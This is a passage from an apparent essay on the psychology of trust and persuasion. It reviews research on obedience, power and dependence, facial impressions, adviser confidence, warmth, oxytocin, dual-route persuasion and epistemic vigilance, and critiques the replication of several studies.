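| It is absolutely essential that you continue | 23.0 | 56% |
| You have no other choice, you must continue | 19.5 | 44% |

On average, people who read that the experiment required them to continue went further than people who read the order or the polite request. Haslam, Reicher and Birney go too far in concluding that people don't naturally obey orders and will do something unpleasant only for a cause they identify with. Of the people who read the order, 44% continued to the end, a larger share than among those who read the polite request, although with groups this small the difference may be due to chance. Calling a family lazy on a web page is also a much milder act than shocking a screaming man, and no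 experimenter stood beside the participants.

It is also unclear why the second prod worked. A separate group of 25 people had classed each phrase as a request, an order, a reference to science or a justification. How often they classed a phrase as a reference to science rose in exact proportion to how often they classed it as a justification. Participants may therefore have cared about science in particular or wanted any reason at all. Even the successful prod gave them very little reason, since it didn't explain why the experiment required them to go on.

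Later experiments support the idea that the cause matters. *Engaged followership and toxic science* (Birney, 2022) describes studies in which participants did a similar online task after learning that it would advance either neuroscience or social science. In the first two studies, participants who thought they were helping neuroscience, which people tend to see as the more typical science, completed more trials.

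### Whether participants obeyed, believed or doubted

Milgram argued that people who accept an authority enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as instruments of someone else's will and no longer feel responsible for what they do. This is consistent with the importance of firm directions, but it does not easily explain the refusals. Someone who had handed over responsibility for his actions should not have argued with the experimenter, and he should have been more likely to obey a direct order than a polite request.

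According to the rival theory, engaged followership, participants continued because they believed in the research and saw the experimenter as representing it. Answers to a questionnaire given after the picture task support only part of this. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants averaged 5.0 for identification with the study's goals but only 3.0 for identification with the researchers. Haslam, Reicher and Birney reply that people can follow a leader they don't like if he stands for something they value. That is true of many leaders, but it makes the theory harder to test, because warmth toward the experimenter would also have counted as support.

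Other participants may not have believed that they were hurting anyone. *Normalizing trust* (Hollander and Turowetz, 2017) examines interviews that Milgram's staff recorded immediately after the experiment. People who had gone to the end often said they had not thought the learner was really in danger, though they had an obvious motive to say so whether or not it was true. In a follow-up questionnaire that Milgram reported in 1974, about 56% of participants said they had fully believed the shocks were painful, and another 24% said they had believed it despite some doubts.

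Milgram's defenders also argue that the distress of many participants, who sweated, trembled and begged to stop, suggests they believed the deception. But their distress doesn't prove this, because people can be distressed by a situation they know is fake. In *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006) had people give shocks to a computer-generated woman. The participants knew she wasn't real, but those who could see and hear her still tended to show signs of stress.

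The reason a man doubted the harm matters for the study of trust. One who thought the shocks were real, but believed a scientist at Yale would never let anyone come to harm, was trusting the experimenter with little explanation, whereas one who had guessed that the learner was an actor was only playing along.

### How dependence might raise trust

According to Hardin, people should trust those who have an interest in looking after them. This gives weaker parties a reason to be cautious. Suppose a supplier has only one customer, and that customer has ten suppliers. She needs him far more than he needs her, so he would lose little by treating her badly. If she thinks about his incentives, she should trust him less than he trusts her.

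*Power Decreases Trust in Social Exchange* (Schilke, Reimann and Cook, 2015) reports a series of experiments in which people with less power trusted more, across several tasks and measures. One experiment used a version of the trust game in which some players could easily switch partners and others couldn't, so those with fewer alternatives depended more on the partner they had.

Their explanation is motivated cognition, the tendency to reach conclusions that one wants to be true. In *More Power Means Less Trust* (2015), an account from Eller College, the business school where Schilke and Reimann work, Reimann says that feeling at the mercy of someone powerful and predatory is too uncomfortable, so people prefer to believe that the person is trustworthy. Statistical analysis of the experiments was consistent with a chain in which having less power made participants more hopeful, hope made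 them see their partners as more benevolent, and seeing them that way increased trust. But the researchers controlled only who had power, so other differences between hopeful and less hopeful people could account for the later links.

Cary Wu and Rima Wilkes objected in 2016 that players with good alternatives don't need to trust their partner. They may keep their money because they have better uses for it, in which case the game measures who has to take a risk more than who trusts whom. Schilke and colleagues restated their claim in a reply, *Power, whether situational or durable, decreases both relational and generalized trust* (2016).

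A more serious problem is that the trust game result failed to replicate. In the supplementary material to *Relative power and interpersonal trust*, Du Plessis, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) report an attempt with about 50 people in each condition. They found no significant difference between players with more and less power (p = .27), and the trend was in the opposite direction to the original result. They acknowledge that their sample may have been too small, or their version less realistic than the original.

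Their other experiments also count against the idea. In most of them, people with less power than their partner trusted the partner less than people with equal power did, and people with more power often trusted less too. In two experiments that used McAllister's statements, the less powerful scored lower on judgement-based trust than the more powerful. Du Plessis and colleagues suggest that inequality makes people on both sides think their interests conflict, which is closer to Hardin's view.

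Dependence may still affect how people see institutions. In *The Legitimation of Inequality*, Van der Toorn summarises five studies she published with Tom Tyler and John Jost in 2011. In three field studies, in educational, political and legal settings, people who depended more on an authority thought it more legitimate, even after the researchers allowed for how fair its procedures and how favourable its decisions were. In two experiments that varied dependence, participants who depended more on the authority were also more willing to defer to it. They also judged their own outcomes more favourable, although everyone had received the same outcome. Van der Toorn and her co-authors attribute this to system justification, a motive to see one's own society as fair.

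A larger experiment outside the United States found the reverse. Mazepus and van Leeuwen (2019), in *Fairness matters when responding to disasters*, asked 2,677 students in the Netherlands, France, Poland, Ukraine and Russia to imagine that a flood had hit their region. In some versions, the flood had damaged the student's home and left the family short of food, and in others the family had lost only a car. Students in the more dependent position rated the government's legitimacy slightly lower (3.74 out of 7, compared with 3.97). Fairness had a much larger effect. Students gave 4.31 to a government that helped everyone in need and 3.41 to one that left some groups out.

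Mazepus and van Leeuwen acknowledge that an imagined flood is a poor substitute for real dependence, and that some students may have expected an insurer to replace the car. Their result agrees with the psychologist Mark Brandt's 2013 analysis of large surveys, in which people with low incomes or little education did not generally trust authorities more than other people did. But the American studies measured how dependent people felt, and a poor person may not feel dependent on the government.

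The effect may also require people to accept the inequality. *Trust as a mechanism of system justification* describes a trust game in which poorer players trusted richer partners more than richer players trusted poorer ones, but only when the difference in income seemed legitimate. When players had ended up poor through an unfair procedure, the difference in trust disappeared.

Even when dependence raises trust, it is a bad reason to trust someone. A patient who can reach only one surgeon may take comfort in believing he is kind, but her lack of choice doesn't make him kinder or more skilled. Her trust might also fail Baier's test, because she could lose it on learning that it came from fear of the alternative.

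### From obedience to trust

People can obey someone they don't trust, so Milgram's experiments don't by themselves show that explanations are unnecessary for trust. Many participants obeyed a stranger who explained almost nothing, but they may not have trusted him. A junior doctor may stay late to avoid bad shifts, and the men who lied to Milgram's experimenter over the phone were trying to avoid a confrontation without doing what he asked.

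Milgram's participants also knew more than the argument suggests. The experimenter had told them that the study was about memory, and they had volunteered to help with it. That purpose was false, but it is hard to know how many would have started without it. Burger's participants refused once the experimenter had only a bare order left to give.

Some participants probably did trust the experimenter without much explanation, but obedience rates can't show how many. Obedience fell sharply when he left the room. People may have been complying without trust and stopped once nobody was pressuring them, or they may have trusted him all along and stopped because no expert was there to protect the learner if something went wrong. Distinguishing between these possibilities requires a measure of trust that is separate from obedience. Van der Toorn and her co-authors combined trust and confidence in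 an authority with willingness to defer to it in one measure, so a high score could come partly from people who saw no alternative.

Haslam, Reicher and Birney measured people's attitudes separately from their persistence in the picture task. The prods changed how long people continued, but made no significant difference to how much they identified with the researchers or how positive they felt about them. Only 68 of the 100 participants completed the attitude questions, and people who had seen the most effective prod were overrepresented among them, so the study could have missed a small effect.

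## Faces, voices, confidence and warmth

Most patients are under no pressure to obey a surgeon when they meet him, and they start to form an opinion of him before he gives any reasons. They see his face and hear how confident and warm he sounds. Any of these cues may change how much they trust him, whether or not it predicts how well he will treat them.

The rule for updating odds that Goldman applied to experts also works for cues. Suppose 60% of careful surgeons have a steady gaze, but only 50% of careless ones do. A steady gaze is then weak evidence of care. It multiplies the odds that a surgeon is careful by 60/50, or 1.2, so a patient who started with even odds should move to about 55%. If blue eyes are equally common among careful and careless surgeons, they multiply the odds by 1 and are not evidence. A steady gaze would also stop being evidence if careless surgeons learned that patients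 look for it and practised until 60% of them had one. Cues that few people can change, such as the shape of their jaw, are much harder to fake than a steady gaze, which almost anyone can learn.

### First impressions from faces

In 2006, Janine Willis and Alexander Todorov showed people unfamiliar faces for a tenth of a second, half a second or a full second, and asked them to judge traits such as trustworthiness and competence. Judgements after a tenth of a second correlated strongly with those that other people made without a time limit. A longer look did not significantly raise the correlation, but it did make people more confident. A patient who studies her surgeon's face for longer may therefore just become surer of her first impression.

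Such impressions correlate with election results. In *Inferences of Competence from Faces Predict Election Outcomes* (Todorov, 2005), participants saw photographs of the winner and runner-up in races for the US Congress and chose the one who looked more competent. The researchers discarded a pair if a participant recognised either face. The candidate participants judged more competent had won 71.6% of 95 Senate races and 66.8% of 600 House races. Guessing would be right half the time. When 40 other people saw each pair for only a second, their choices matched 67.6% of the Senate results.

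Ratings of how honest, trustworthy or likable the candidates looked did not predict their share of the vote. If faces influenced voters, they seem to have looked for signs of ability rather than integrity.

The study cannot show that faces changed anyone's vote. Stronger candidates may have had better photographers, for example, or parties may have run their most impressive-looking candidates in races they expected to win. Looking competent still predicted the result after the researchers allowed for how old, attractive and familiar the candidates looked.

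Todorov found no good evidence that people can judge character accurately from faces. He notes that the captain of the *Beagle* almost refused to take Charles Darwin on the voyage because he thought a man with Darwin's nose would lack energy and determination.

A wrong impression could matter even more in court. *Facial Trustworthiness Predicts Extreme Criminal-Sentencing Outcomes* (Wilson and Rule, 2015) compares murderers sentenced to death in Florida with murderers sentenced to life in prison. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Trustworthiness of an Inmate's Face May Seal His Fate* reports that 208 Americans rated photographs of 371 men on death row and of other men of the same age and race who were serving life for first-degree murder. The raters did not know that the men were prisoners, but on average they thought the men on death row looked less trustworthy. The same pattern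 appeared among men who had been convicted but later exonerated, so the link probably does not exist because worse criminals look less trustworthy. *Hypothetical Sentencing Decisions Are Associated With Actual Capital Punishment Outcomes*, also by Wilson and Rule, found the link again among prisoners in Arkansas.

Kramer and Gardner (2019), in *Facial trustworthiness and criminal sentencing*, tried to replicate the result with the original photographs, with several photographs of each man, and with a larger group of men, but found little support for it in any of the three studies. They also found that the choice of photograph significantly affected how people judged a man. This is a problem for the original study because the jurors saw the man in court, not his prison photograph. A man may also look grimmer in a photograph taken after he arrived on death row.

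*Reducing Facial Stereotype Bias in Consequential Social Judgments* (Hong, 2023) did find a very small link between looking trustworthy and avoiding a death sentence in 400 of the original photographs, all of white men. A man who looked one standard deviation more trustworthy had 6% lower odds of a death sentence. If half the men in a group had been sentenced to death, that would lower his chance from 50% to about 48.5%. Even if the link is real, a juror's impression of a face explains very little about who is sentenced to death.

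The same research suggests that people can unlearn these impressions. Before rating the prisoners, some participants memorised facts about 20 other faces. Most of the trustworthy-looking faces were paired with bad behaviour, such as taking a bribe to raise a student's grade, and most of the untrustworthy-looking ones with good behaviour, such as volunteering at a homeless shelter. The trained participants' ratings no longer predicted who had received a death sentence. Earlier attempts that simply told people faces are a poor guide to trustworthiness had not worked.

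### Whether a face predicts how someone will behave

It is easier to test whether a player in a trust game is trustworthy than whether a politician or a prisoner is. For *Can people detect the trustworthiness of strangers based on their facial appearance?* (2022), Jaeger, Oud and colleagues photographed 31 people in Zurich who had decided how much they would return if another player sent them 10 Swiss francs. They returned 6.78 francs on average, so a player who trusted them could expect to lose money.

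The researchers then showed 56 students only a photograph of each of these people and let them choose whether to send that person money. The students sent money more often to people they thought looked trustworthy, but no more often to people who returned more. Over the 31 rounds, their choices were worth an average of 257 francs, compared with 260 francs for tossing a coin and 310 francs for never sending anything. Another 75 students saw photographs that software had altered to make the face look more or less trustworthy. The odds of receiving money were 2.7 times as high for the more trustworthy-looking version of the same person.

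Some of the students might have sent money out of politeness rather than trust, so the researchers asked another 266 students to predict how much each person had returned and paid them more for better predictions. These students did no better than chance, even when they could see the person's hair as well.

Other studies have found that people can judge trustworthiness from faces with slight accuracy. Foo, Sutherland and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy in Facial Trustworthiness Impressions*, pooled the research and found a correlation of .14 between how trustworthy people looked and how trustworthy they were. If both qualities follow a bell curve, someone who always chose the more trustworthy-looking of two strangers would pick the more trustworthy person about 54% of the time. Foo and colleagues think this accuracy is unlikely to be of practical use.

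Jaeger and colleagues also discuss a theoretical reason to expect little accuracy in judging honesty from faces. If honest people had a recognisable kind of face, a dishonest person with the same kind of face could profit from everyone's trust. Over time, such people would become more common and the face would become a worse guide. This argument applies less well to how people move and talk. Jaeger and colleagues cite earlier findings that people can sometimes pick out cooperative partners after a brief meeting, which gives them much more to go on than a still photograph of a neutral face.

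### Confident advisers

People often treat an adviser's confidence as a sign of knowledge, which is called the confidence heuristic. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004), students compared two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chances that various shares would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, meaning that shares he gave a 70% chance of rising rose about 70% of the time. The other was overconfident and gave more extreme estimates. Students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three experiments. In the two experiments that examined perceived knowledge, an adviser's confidence affected how much students thought he knew.

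That preference could cost people money. Suppose a client can make a bet that wins £100 if a share rises and loses £300 if it falls. The calibrated adviser puts the chance of a rise at 70%, which means the bet would lose £20 on average and she should refuse it. The overconfident adviser puts the chance at 95%, which makes the bet seem worth £80. Both advisers think the share will probably rise, but the overconfident one's estimate would lead her to accept a bet that loses money on average.

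Confidence can make an adviser less credible once people see him make a mistake. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments on witnesses. In one, described in The Psychologist, participants heard from two witnesses to a car accident and at first believed the confident one more. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day, participants found the unconfident witness more credible, who had not claimed to be sure of the detail she got wrong.

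In later experiments with opposing witnesses, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney found that neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom people believed. People cared about whether the witness's confidence was justified. The researchers think people rely on confidence because, without other information, they assume that confident people are more likely to be right.

This seems sensible, but people have to notice that an adviser is badly calibrated. One wrong statement from a confident witness is easy to notice, but comparing a list of percentages with how shares later performed takes some work. That may be why Price and Stone's students still preferred the overconfident adviser. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* reports that adults used calibration to judge speakers, while children of five and six used only confidence and accuracy. Adults relied less on calibration when they had to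 do another task at the same time, so a frightened patient may judge speakers more as the children did.

Some people are suspicious of too much confidence from the start. According to *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, people who think more reflectively tend to see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. An adviser can also seem more expert by being sure about some predictions and unsure about others, even if he is less confident on average. A surgeon who says he is certain about the diagnosis but unsure how long recovery will take may therefore impress a reflective patient more than a surgeon who says he is certain about both.

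A witness's confidence can be good evidence when he first identifies someone and poor evidence by the time of the trial. Wixted and Wells (2017) describe how police sometimes used to show a witness a line-up made up entirely of suspects. The witness might hesitantly pick one, and the officer would tell him that he was clearly right. He was more confident the next time he was asked, and at trial the jury saw a man who was sincerely sure of himself. His confidence had grown without his learning anything more about the crime, so a jury would do better to ask how sure he was when he first made his choice.

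Surgeons can sound confident without harming their reputations if patients never find out how often they are wrong. A weather forecaster who is always certain will soon look foolish, but a surgeon who tells every patient that the operation will go well may look foolish only to the few for whom it doesn't, and they rarely meet the surgeon's other patients.

### Why people give too little weight to advice

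Although people are drawn to confident advisers, they usually give advice too little weight, typically moving only about 30% of the way from their own estimate to the adviser's. Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger proposed in 2000 that this happens because people know the reasons for their own opinion but not for the adviser's. For example, a woman who guesses that a jar holds 100 coins may remember counting ten layers of about ten coins, but she knows only that the adviser guessed 140.

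If Yaniv and Kleinberger are right, advisers could gain influence by explaining themselves, and people's resistance to advice would be a reasonable response to missing information. But people may also resist advice because they think they are better judges than the adviser, or because they start from their own estimate and don't move far enough from it, as people often do with any number they have in mind.

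In 2018, Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues tested whether people favour an answer because they know the reasons behind it. Participants answered questions and then saw another person's answer beside their own, but on some questions the researchers had secretly swapped the two. If so, participants should have moved toward the supposed advice on those questions, because it was really their own answer. Instead, they favoured the answer they wrongly believed was theirs. They may have quickly made up reasons for it, but time pressure did not weaken the preference, which is some evidence against this explanation.

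Trouche and colleagues suggest that people are cautious about advice because advisers' interests often differ from their own. If so, a patient might give a surgeon's advice more weight after learning that he earns nothing from the operation, even if he did not explain his recommendation. The experiments show that missing reasons do not fully explain why people give advice too little weight. But they used short questions from strangers and did not test whether good reasons make people take more advice.

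People also take advice for social reasons. Nigel Harvey and Ilan Fischer found in 1997 that people moved somewhat toward advice even when the adviser had less training than they did, perhaps because it feels rude to reject help completely. A weight of 0.3 on advice can therefore partly reflect politeness. Jack Soll and Richard Larrick pointed out in 2009 that many people either ignore an adviser or move halfway toward the advice, so the average weight can be 0.3 even if hardly anyone moves 30% of the way.

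### Warmth and tone of voice

A surgeon's tone of voice is related to whether patients sue. In a 2002 study, Nalini Ambady and colleagues took ten-second clips from recordings of surgeons talking to patients and filtered the sound so that listeners could hear the tone but not the words. Raters who knew nothing about the surgeons judged how each one sounded. Surgeons who sounded more dominant were more likely to have faced malpractice claims, with 2.7 times the odds for each step up in the rating. Those who sounded more concerned were less likely to have faced claims, though this result was less certain.

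These surgeons may not have been worse at surgery. Research on hospitals in New York in the 1980s found that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence made a claim, and that many who did claim had not been injured by negligence. Whether a patient sues therefore depends on more than the surgeon's mistakes. A patient whose surgeon speaks kindly may forgive an error that another patient would sue over. The study of surgeons' tone also measured it after the claims, so being sued may have made some surgeons sound colder.

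Experiments give better evidence that a caring manner raises trust. In 2014, Marij Hillen and colleagues showed cancer patients one of eight versions of a filmed consultation. The oncologist expressed more competence, honesty or caring in some versions than in others, and each of the three increased trust. Because the researchers varied them separately, the effect of caring cannot have come from the doctor also saying things that showed more competence or honesty. But the patients were judging a doctor in a film, who was not going to treat them.

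Even a little kindness can change how patients feel. In a 1999 study by Linda Fogarty and colleagues, women watched an oncologist explain treatments for breast cancer. Some saw a version with about 40 seconds of extra compassion, in which he acknowledged how hard the experience was and promised to stay with the patient through it. These women found him more caring and were less anxious afterwards than the others, but they did not remember more of what he said about the treatments.

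Warmth can be good evidence of benevolence. A surgeon who rings a patient the evening after her operation has given up some of his own time, which he is more likely to do if he cares about her. A sympathetic voice is weaker evidence because it takes less effort and hospitals can train staff to use one. A chatbot can produce kind words without any effort. But a patient can't judge from even sincere warmth whether a surgeon can stop a bleeding artery, because one with shaky hands may care about her as much as one with steady hands and sound just as kind.

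People don't judge warmth and competence separately. In 2017, Gordon Kraft-Todd and colleagues showed people photographs of doctors who either faced a patient and made eye contact or looked away. Participants rated the attentive doctors as both warmer and more competent. The photographs gave no evidence that the doctors understood the patient's symptoms, though eye contact may help a doctor notice them.

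A very unpleasant manner may also be a slight warning about ability. William Cooper and colleagues reported in 2017 that patients of the surgeons with the most complaints from earlier patients had about 14% more complications than patients of the surgeons with the fewest. The complaints included rudeness and poor communication. One possible reason is that nurses who notice a mistake are less willing to speak up to a rude surgeon. But most patients in both groups had no complications, and the finding doesn't help a patient compare two pleasant surgeons.

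In some kinds of treatment, warmth is part of doing the job well. In a trial published in 2008, Ted Kaptchuk and colleagues gave sham acupuncture to people with irritable bowel syndrome. After three weeks, 28% of patients on a waiting list reported adequate relief, compared with 44% of those treated by a businesslike practitioner and 62% of those treated by a warm, attentive and confident one. Patients with a painful condition may therefore be right to expect better results from a warm practitioner, although warmth will not clear a physical obstruction such as a blocked bile duct.

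### Passing moods and oxytocin

People's trust in someone can change for reasons unrelated to that person. In experiments published in 2005, Jennifer Dunn and Maurice Schweitzer had people recall events that made them feel emotions such as happiness or anger, then asked how much they trusted someone unconnected with those events. Happiness increased trust and anger reduced it. A patient who has just argued with a parking attendant may therefore trust her surgeon less.

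The effect disappeared when people were aware of what had caused their emotion, or when they knew the other person well. A patient who realises that she is still angry about the parking attendant can probably set that anger aside. Such moods should matter most at a first meeting, when she knows little about the surgeon.

Researchers once thought that oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth and bonding, raises trust. In an experiment published in 2005, Michael Kosfeld and colleagues had men play a trust game after using a nasal spray containing either oxytocin or a placebo. Of the 29 men in each group who could send money, 13 sent the maximum after oxytocin and 6 after the placebo. Oxytocin made no difference when a random mechanism decided how much they got back, so it did not seem simply to make them more willing to gamble. It also did not make the men who received money return more,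 so the effect, if real, was limited to trusting others.

Later studies had mixed results, and in some of them, unlike in the original, the players had no contact before the game. Carolyn Declerck and colleagues, including Ernst Fehr, an economist from the original team, therefore ran a much larger replication and published it in 2020. They tested 677 men, enough to be very likely to detect an effect of the size first reported. Oxytocin did not increase trust among men who, like those in the original experiment, had brief contact with the other players. It may have increased trust among less trusting men who had no contact, but the researchers found this hint only when they searched the data afterwards, and they say it needs confirmation.

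## Arguments and cues in persuasion

A patient forms an impression of her surgeon's face and voice, then hears why he wants to operate. She may weigh his reasons, or she may agree because he seems like someone who would know. Social psychologists have tried to work out when people do each. Their experiments mostly measure agreement with a claim rather than trust in the speaker. But an experimenter can change what a speaker says without changing who is speaking, or the reverse, which is hard to do in a real consultation.

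### Two routes to agreement

The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo call careful thought about the arguments the *central route* to persuasion. On the *peripheral route*, people respond to a cue, such as the speaker's expertise, looks or confidence, and need not think about the arguments. *Central and Peripheral Routes* describes two ways this can happen. People may think better or worse of a proposal because they associate it with something pleasant or unpleasant, such as a good meal they were eating when they heard about it. Or they may make a simple inference, for example that a plan is probably sound because a professor supports it.

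Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, drew a similar distinction. Systematic processing means judging whether the arguments support the conclusion. Heuristic processing means applying a simple rule learned from experience, such as that experts are usually right, or that people tend to agree with those they like. Rules save effort but lead to more mistakes, because people accept or reject some conclusions that they would have judged differently on a closer look. Chaiken therefore expected people to examine the arguments when a wrong opinion could have bad consequences for them.

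On both theories, a patient deciding about her own operation should listen to the reasons more closely than a friend who hears about it. Her opinion should also last longer, because she has thought of more things that support it.

### When the outcome affects the listener

In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981), 145 students at the University of Missouri listened to a recording that called for final-year students to pass a comprehensive exam to graduate. Half learned that the university might make such changes the following year, when they would still be there, and the other half that it might do so in ten years. Half thought the proposal came from a commission chaired by a Princeton professor, and the other half thought it came from a class at a local high school.

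Each recording gave eight arguments. The strong version included evidence that test scores had stopped falling at universities with such an exam. One argument in the weak version was that a friend of the author had taken the exam and now had a prestigious academic job.

Students agreed significantly more with the commission than with the school class when the exam was ten years away. When the exam might affect them, the source made no significant difference, and argument quality influenced them more than it influenced the other students.

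The arguments also changed what students thought of the speaker. On a scale from 1 to 11, they rated his qualifications at an average of 7.6 after strong arguments and 4.9 after weak ones. The source made a smaller difference, with averages of 6.8 for the commission and 5.7 for the school class. The students seem to have inferred his ability from his arguments, much as Goldman thinks a novice can.

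In Chaiken's first experiment, students read an interview with a university administrator who said either that he enjoyed working with undergraduates or that he found them irresponsible and immature. He then gave two or six arguments for a position, such as that people should sleep much less than eight hours a night. Students who expected to discuss that topic at a later session were persuaded more by six arguments than by two, whether or not he was likable. Students who expected to discuss something else were persuaded more by the likable administrator, however many arguments he gave. When an experimenter phoned about ten days later, pretending to conduct a campus survey, opinion changes that came from the arguments had lasted better than those that came from liking him.

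Petty and colleagues pointed out that this design has a weakness because the number of arguments can itself act as a cue. A student can notice that a message has six arguments without thinking about any of them, and may side with whoever gives more arguments. For this reason, Petty and colleagues always used eight arguments in their own recordings.

Later evidence on personal stakes is less consistent. Johnson and Eagly argue that different research traditions have measured "involvement" in different ways. The doctoral dissertation *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion* says that tests of whether personal stakes make people weigh arguments fairly have given "somewhat unstable results". It proposes that stakes have this effect only when people know little about the topic beforehand, and reports two experiments that gave this idea some support.

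### Listeners who care but cannot judge

A patient facing surgery has good reason to weigh the surgeon's arguments but may not be able to. The Missouri students knew enough about exams to tell strong arguments for one from weak ones, whereas few patients know enough about bile ducts to judge a surgeon's arguments about them.

In a 1996 study by Joel Cooper and colleagues, mock jurors watched an expert testify about whether exposure to a chemical had made a man ill. Impressive credentials made the expert more persuasive when his testimony was complicated, but made little difference when it was easy to follow. The jurors who relied on credentials may have had no better way to judge the testimony, as Hardwig would expect of laypeople. Jurors are supposed to take their task seriously, so laziness may not be the explanation.

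Cues can also affect how people interpret an argument. In 1994, Chaiken and Durairaj Maheswaran had students read about a new telephone answering machine in a text that came either from a respected consumer magazine or from a shop's sales leaflet. Some students believed their opinions would help decide whether the machine went on sale. When the text made a clearly good or bad case, these students judged the machine mainly on what the text said. When the case was ambiguous, they judged the machine more favourably if the text came from the magazine, partly because they saw the machine's features more positively.

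A similar process may explain why nurses who trusted their management were more likely to believe the reasons it gave. Relying on a cue can be reasonable, though. A commission on higher education probably knows more about exams than a class of teenagers, and a student with little at stake saves time by assuming so.

### An empty reason at the photocopier

*The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) tested whether people respond to the form of a reason without noticing that it is empty. An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use a photocopier at a university in New York and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request, and some also heard that the experimenter was in a rush. Others heard a placebic explanation, which has the form of a reason but adds no information. The explanation was "because I have to make copies", which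 is true of anyone who wants to use a photocopier. The researchers counted the favour as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

| People who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 9 of 15 (60%) | 14 of 15 (93%) | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| Large favour | 6 of 25 (24%) | 6 of 25 (24%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |
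| Both | 15 of 40 (37.5%) | 20 of 40 (50%) | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for a small favour, but no better than giving no reason for a large one. Langer and colleagues concluded that people handle small favours by following a script, agreeing when given any reason, and consider the reason itself when agreeing would take some effort. This fits the two-route theories well, because the empty reason did not sway the people with more to lose.

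The evidence for this is thin. The best-known result, the difference between 60% and 93%, is a difference of five people. The statistician Andrew Gelman calculates in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024) that this difference of 33 percentage points has a standard error of 14 points, a measure of how much such a figure varies by chance. The claim that empty reasons help with small favours but not large ones is even less certain, because the estimate behind it has a standard error of 19 points. Giving a real reason appeared to help with large favours, but this could also be due to chance.

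The design had other weaknesses. The size of the favour depended partly on how much each person had to copy, so the people who were asked for small favours may have differed in other ways from those asked for large ones. A male experimenter who knew the hypothesis ran half of the sessions.

Another experiment in the same paper is no more conclusive. Langer and colleagues posted a pointless five-question survey to 40 doctors and 40 other people. Some covering letters had a form the researchers considered familiar, such as a signed request, and others had an unfamiliar one, such as a signed demand. Among the doctors, 55% returned the survey if the letter was familiar and 32% if it was unfamiliar. Among the other people, 20% returned it if the letter was familiar and 37% if it was unfamiliar. The researchers suggested that the non-doctors were used to different kinds of letter, but thought of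 this explanation only after seeing the results.

Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, reports a partial replication in which the content of a reason did matter. In a study of 82 people, fewer agreed to let someone use a photocopier first if she said she didn't want to wait than if she said she felt really sick. Both sentences have the form of a reason, so people responding only to form should have agreed equally often. Two further studies, of 42 and 96 people, also failed to reproduce the original pattern. Langer and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that people are sometimes mindless, not that they always are.

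That reply is fair to the original paper but not to the way others have used it. Gelman quotes a business book that leaves out the large favour and claims that persuasion came from the power of the word "because". Even if the result is real, it shows that an empty reason can get a stranger to wait while someone copies five pages. Someone who agrees to wait may just think the request polite, and doesn't need to trust the person who makes it. (Computer scientists have since adapted the idea to test empty explanations from software.)

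### Explanations with irrelevant neuroscience

People may also be more satisfied with a poor explanation if it sounds scientific. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people descriptions of real psychological findings, such as that people who know a fact tend to overestimate how many others know it. Each description came with either a good explanation or a bad one that only restated the finding. Some versions added that brain scans had linked the effect to a brain area known to be involved in such tasks, but this information did not improve the explanation's logic.

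People without training in neuroscience, and students taking a course in it, found explanations more satisfying when they included irrelevant neuroscience, but experts did not. The effect was strongest for bad explanations, which became harder to recognise as bad. All three groups still thought the good explanations were better than the bad ones.

Other researchers have repeated the result, though pictures of brains seem to matter less than words about them. In 2013, Robert Michael and colleagues reported ten experiments with almost 2,000 people in which adding a brain image to an article made little or no difference to how convincing people found it. Emily Hopkins, Weisberg and Jordan Taylor found in 2016 that people also prefer explanations in other fields that mention a more basic science, as when a biological explanation refers to chemistry. People may have learned that good explanations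 often do this, and so apply a sensible rule where it fails.

In 2024, Elizabeth Bennett and Peter McLaughlin pooled 60 experiments and found that irrelevant neuroscience had a modest effect overall. It increased people's satisfaction and their sense of understanding more than it affected how convincing they found a claim or what verdict they gave as mock jurors. A patient may therefore feel that a technical explanation helped her, even though it had little effect on her decision.

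### Whether people are easily fooled

Experiments like these can make people seem gullible. In *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), the cognitive scientists Dan Sperber, Hugo Mercier and colleagues argue that people are better at protecting themselves from bad information than this suggests. Their case rests partly on how communication could have evolved:

1. Speakers often have something to gain by misleading their listeners.
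2. If listeners believed whatever they heard, speakers would mislead them so often that listening would no longer be worthwhile.
3. People would then stop listening, but in fact they depend heavily on what others tell them.
4. So listeners must be able to filter out enough false information to make listening worthwhile.

The argument implies only that the filters must work well enough on average, which leaves room for many mistakes. They may also work best in the conditions they evolved in, where people talked mostly about familiar matters with neighbours they would meet again. Neither condition holds for a patient who has just met a specialist.

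According to Sperber, Mercier and colleagues, people check whether a speaker is competent and well-meaning, and whether the claim fits with what they already believe. If a surgeon tells a patient something that conflicts with her own view, she can reject it or change her mind, depending partly on how much she trusts him. If he also gives her an argument, she can accept a conclusion that she would not have taken on his word. On this view, explanations are most useful where trust is lacking.

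In a well-known challenge, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues argued in 1990 that people at first believe everything they hear and reject false ideas only with further effort. They taught participants the supposed meanings of words in a foreign language, then told them whether each meaning was true or false. Interrupting participants made them more likely to remember false meanings as true, but not to remember true ones as false. Tobias Richter and colleagues replied in 2009 that people could not judge such sentences for themselves. When Richter's team used statements that conflicted with common knowledge, such as that soft soap is edible, interruptions did not stop participants from rejecting them.

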